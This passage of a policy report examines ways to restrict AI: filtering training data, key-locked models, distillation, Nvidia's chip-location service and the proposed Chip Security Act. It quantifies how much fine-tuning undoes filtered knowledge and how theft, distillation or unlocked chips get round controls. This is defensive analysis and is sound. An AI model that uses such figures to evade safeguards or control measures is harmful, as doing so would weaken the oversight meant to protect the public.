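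Researchers have since made the filters more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computation by a factor of only about 30. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to restore the filtered model's medical ability as to restore that of a model that had learned medicine and then had the knowledge suppressed.

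The strongest result of 2026 came in November from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, then used some of the discarded text to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction on that text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The last column compares that number with the size of the model's original training data, assuming 20 tokens per weight, roughly what they used.

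| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase | Share of original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times | 0.010% |

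Larger models gained more from suppression, which is encouraging for developers who would use it on much larger ones. But the amount of retraining needed to relearn the material did not grow relative to the original training. Two million tokens is about 1.6 million words, or perhaps 16 long books, and one H100 could process them in about half a minute at the chip speed assumed earlier. If the share of training tokens stayed at 0.01 percent, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 2 billion tokens of medical text to catch up, though four small models are weak evidence for that extrapolation.

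DETER's 2 million tokens and Deep Ignorance's 300 million are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi report how much fine-tuning an attack needed to succeed against a smaller model, measured by how well the model predicted text. O'Brien and colleagues report how much fine-tuning their larger models withstood, measured by a question-based test. DETER is also only weeks old, and the record of earlier defenses is a good reason to wait for other teams to attack it.

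Knowledge is probably the easiest thing to leave out of a model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work for whole scientific or engineering fields but does little to prevent simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome. Chip licenses that applied only to large training runs would add little to the burden. The whole attack on a Deep Ignorance model took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a millionth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

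### What this means for models that need a key

In key-dependent models, such as El Feghali and colleagues' tiered models, the public version lacks an ability that the key unlocks. A user who is refused the key can fine-tune the public version on suitable text until it acquires a similar ability. The lock's strength therefore depends on whichever is easier, getting the key or retraining the model.

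The filtering experiments give a rough idea of how much training a model would need to relearn withheld material. In El Feghali and colleagues' system, the public version's own weights are never trained on the private material, so for that material the public version resembles a filtered model. It might be harder to retrain than a filtered model, but it might also be easier, because the keyed weights are in the same file and might give fine-tuning a head start.

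The tests above do not show whether a key adds any protection beyond filtering. None of the 21 models tested by Hossain and colleagues depended on a key, and the filtering studies used ordinary models. A fair comparison would take the public version of a tiered model and an ordinary filtered model of the same size, fine-tune both on the same text, and count the tokens each needs to match the keyed version. If the two counts were equal, the key would give approved users an ability immediately but add no protection beyond filtering.

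Someone who has most of a split model could try to train a replacement for the part the owner withholds. Huang and colleagues' work suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on which layers that part contains.

### Learning from the answers

Keeping the weights on the operator's servers prevents outsiders from retraining the model, except through any fine-tuning service the operator offers. It doesn't prevent distillation, because the operator has to send answers to customers, and those answers can be used to train another model.

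In a threat report published on September 10, Anthropic (2026) described illicit distillation involving 151 million exchanges with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says the report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models except for one distillation case, which involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, among Anthropic's strongest. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in every case.

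If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 500 times what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. An imitator who already had an open-weight model with 70 billion weights would need about 6 × 10²² operations to train it once on all this text, less than 1 percent of the European computation threshold. A hundred H100s could do that in about 18 days.

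The number of exchanges doesn't measure how good the resulting models were. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, though it is in the best position to count the exchanges. A distilled model learns from whichever answers the imitator managed to get. If classifiers blocked nearly all requests about virology, the copy would learn little virology from Claude's answers, even if it became better at programming or mathematics.

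A ban can't take back the answers already sent, so the developer's best chance is to notice the pattern in the prompts early. This is easier on the developer's own servers than on a customer's machines, where it may not see the prompts. Splitting or encrypting the weights would not help, since a distilled model contains none of the original weights.

### Open-weight substitutes

A user who can't get permission for one model can often use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

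How much a refusal matters therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models, which run without anyone's permission, lag its hacking ability by 6 to 12 months, one would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. Such estimates usually rest on broad tests, so the delay for one skill could be longer or shorter. But defenders can use that time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use an open model to exploit them.

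Distillation may shorten the gap between closed and open models, because developers of open models can learn from closed ones. Careful filtering of training data could lengthen the gap for some subjects, but only if the developers of the best open models choose to filter, which a developer who locks its own model cannot control.

### What each lock still controls

| Arrangement | After a theft | If someone retrains a copy | If someone trains on the answers |
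|---|---|---|---|
| Server-held weights | The thief needs no permission | Customers have no copy to retrain | The operator can stop sending answers |
| Encrypted weights on a customer's machine | The file is useless without the key | The customer can't read or change the weights | The developer may not notice |
| Key-dependent model | The thief has only the public version, unless the key leaks too | The ability may return, at a cost nobody has measured | Approved users' answers can still teach another model |
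| Chip license | The stolen model needs permission on licensed chips | So does the retraining | So does training the imitation |

Of these methods, only a chip license can still restrict a model after its weights have leaked. Because the lock is in the chip, it works the same way whether the model was stolen, retrained, distilled or legally downloaded. For the same reason, the license has no effect on a model running on a chip without the lock.

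A thief needs only a small number of unlocked chips to run a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model with a little room left for the computation. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to prevent an attacker from unlocking 10,000 chips. An attacker who unlocked 9,999 could run 769 copies of the model at once.

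## What chipmakers and governments have adopted

A chip license can restrict a stolen or retrained model only if enough chips have the lock, and Nvidia says its GPUs have no such lock. In 2025 and 2026, the company and the US government worked mainly on finding out where chips are. Location checks, like licensing, involve messages between a chip and a distant party, but a chip that fails a location check keeps working until somebody acts on the result.

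### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data-center GPUs in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each machine that sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, these include power use, temperature, how busy the chips are, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. Most of this is for ordinary maintenance, such as finding overheating chips, which run slower, and faulty parts, any one of which can interrupt a job that runs on thousands of chips.

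The service also uses remote attestation to check each GPU's firmware and configuration once a day or on request. At the May release, attestation worked on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The software determines which country a chip is in by measuring the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder, which cited Reuters. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the round trip took 5 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 500 kilometers from the server. A long delay is less informative, because a busy network or an indirect route can also slow communication with a nearby chip.

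Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes operators grouping their own machines by location. The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, show that the software later took over this job and that version 1.5 added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature. Neither document explains how the service would detect a false location, so they give little idea of how well it would work against a dishonest owner.

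### Whether it can switch a chip off

When Nvidia announced the service, it wrote that the software could not modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and that its GPUs contained no kill switches. Nvidia also told Reuters, according to Wccftech, that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or a remote actor disable them. Customers can check part of this because Nvidia published the source code of the program they install.

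The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 list no feature that would switch off a GPU. The closest one lets customers automatically remove machines from their list after the machines have been offline for some time, but this changes only the list. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not turn off smuggled GPUs it discovered through the service, though the data might help it work out how they were smuggled.

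Unlike a chip under a licensing scheme, a GPU that loses contact with Fleet Intelligence shows up as offline and can go on computing.

### A requirement for cloud companies abroad

Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, but gave no starting date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, would use the service's records in audits.

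By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one leading developer might use to train a single model. The new requirement should raise that number, but it relies on Nvidia's customers to install the software, which a smuggler has no reason to do. An auditor might still notice that chips are missing from the records of the company that bought them, and Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

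Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report that described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The shift does not extend to off-switches. A company can require customers to report where their chips are and still oppose built-in kill switches, which Nvidia argued in 2025 would be a permanent flaw.

### Remote users and the Senate hearing

Even perfect proof of a chip's location would not reveal who was using it. A Chinese developer, for example, can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet.

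The Commerce Department issued rules against chip smuggling in November 2026. Companies now need an export license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia said it would apply the rules worldwide and supports legislation that would give them a firmer legal basis.

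An export license differs from the licenses in the chip proposals because the government grants it before shipment and the chip doesn't need it to run.

Remote users are easier to stop than smugglers in one respect, because they depend on a cloud company that can end their access at once. A government that can influence the company can therefore cut off a remote user without any lock in the chip, provided somebody has identified that user.

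Martin also spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Southeast Asia. He worried that the rules would slow business with honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. This is one seller's opinion, but it fits the prediction by supporters of hardware controls that buyers will accept such controls in exchange for access to chips.

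Three days after Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that members of both parties questioned him about chips smuggled into China, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit.

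In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He was talking about oversight of the companies and did not propose that the chips should need continuing permission.

### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on tracking exported chips began as the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Tom Cotton introduced on May 8, 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them. If Commerce found such a measure appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years.

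Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

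Huizenga then offered the measure as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The text is in House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. Its examples include:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
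- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company that keeps them under secure control
- location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are not cryptographic. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. A yearly chip count by an inspector could qualify as a mechanism, so the law might take effect without any changes to the chips.

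Rehman (2026) objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection does not require any. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to limit this kind of preparation.

The bill's deadlines also became longer, as Rehman noted. The last column below assumes that the June text becomes law on December 31, 2026.

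| Step | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 | Latest date under the June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require the further mechanisms | Within 2 years of the assessment, if appropriate | Same period, but Commerce may decline | December 2030 |

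Another, smaller change made a reporting duty optional. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in legal hands. In the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty.

### Required, allowed or excluded

The June text says nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in approved places. The text also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware, or to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States.

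The bill neither requires nor forbids off-switches, and it leaves Commerce's other export control powers intact. Commerce would also have to study methods of preventing unauthorized use, a phrase broad enough to cover licensing. If Commerce tried to require locks on this basis, however, a chipmaker could cite the kill-switch clause as evidence that Congress had not intended them.

The budget estimate also suggests a modest system. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The employees would write regulations, process export applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not include the secure signing systems, running with little interruption, that an authority would need to renew permission for a million chips every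 day.

As of December 5, 2026, the Act was still a proposal. The House had passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, lawmakers were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version. On December 3, the day of the Huang hearing, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that Scott had for the first time signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His support improves the prospects of chip legislation in the year-end defense package.

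### What Nvidia told a congressman

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

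Foster is not neutral, because he wants the bill to pass. But his account became more believable on November 30, when Nvidia itself described Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify chip locations for government audits. The association's word "infeasible" is hard to defend for a service that already covers 100,000 GPUs. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because those GPUs belong to customers who chose to install the software, and smugglers would be less likely to cooperate.

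None of this shows that Nvidia thinks chip licensing is feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. Of the American measures described here, this would come closest to making chips depend on outside permission. It would come closer if the license expired than if a chip needed it only the first time it connected.

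### How soon a lock could cover enough chips

Fleet Intelligence went from announcement to general release in about five months because it is software for chips that customers already own. A hardware lock requires new chips, and Petrie estimated that developing the lock would take two to four years, compared with about a year for the weaker firmware license.

Chips sold without a lock would also stay in use. If the Chip Security Act passed this month and Commerce took all the time the June text allows, it would require hardware locks on exports in December 2030. An unlocked chip sold just before then would stay in service until late 2033 if it lasted three years, or late 2035 if it lasted five.

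Rapid growth in the number of chips makes the delay less serious than those dates suggest. If total computing power keeps doubling every ten months, as Nvidia's has, and a fraction *f* of new computing power has the lock, then after *t* months the locked share of the total is about

*f* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/10)).

This assumes that no old chips retire. Retirements would let the locked share rise somewhat faster, but it could never exceed *f*.

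| New computing power with a lock | Locked share after 10 months | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| Half | 25% | 41% | 48% |
| A quarter | 13% | 20% | 24% |

In the long run, which chips get the lock matters more than how quickly old chips wear out. A rule that applies only to exports leaves out every chip that stays in the United States. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. They keep some of it in other countries, but an export rule would still miss many of the chips that leading American developers use.

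That gap does little harm in catching smugglers, but it would be a serious defect in a system meant to pause dangerous AI work everywhere. For chips inside the United States, though, the government has other tools, such as an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June.

Chips from makers outside the scheme are harder to deal with. The June amendment would require Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips were. Commerce could waive the requirements for American chips if enough foreign chips escaped them and its existing powers could not solve the problem. It would also have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

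The waiver is a reasonable response to Rohlf's objection that adversaries will use chips without locks, because it would keep American companies from losing sales to a rule that no longer worked. But it also means that the share of chips under the rule could fall suddenly just as unregulated ones became common. That is acceptable to exporters when the rule only tracks chips. Governments that relied on chip licenses to enforce an agreement would instead need a way to bring in the makers of the unregulated chips.

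### Calls to pace AI and keep it under human control

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

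The letter and the Compact are both too broad to count as calls for off-switches. The letter's request covers tools in general, which could include chip licenses, but also inspections or better ways to measure how fast AI research is moving. The Compact's four subjects are similarly broad. A government could keep a promise of human oversight by requiring people to approve important decisions, even if the AI system could still run without anyone's permission.

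Tracking could still help with either goal. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it might later help verify a treaty. Governments that agreed to limit large training runs would need to know where the chips were before they could inspect them or refuse them licenses. But the record would omit chips in the United States, and a rival government would probably insist on seeing those too.

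If the Compact or a later agreement did lead to hardware locks, the locks would take years to have much effect. If governments agreed on a lock at the end of 2027 and every new chip had it as soon as chipmakers finished developing it, locked chips would reach 96 percent of computing power between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035, by the estimates above.
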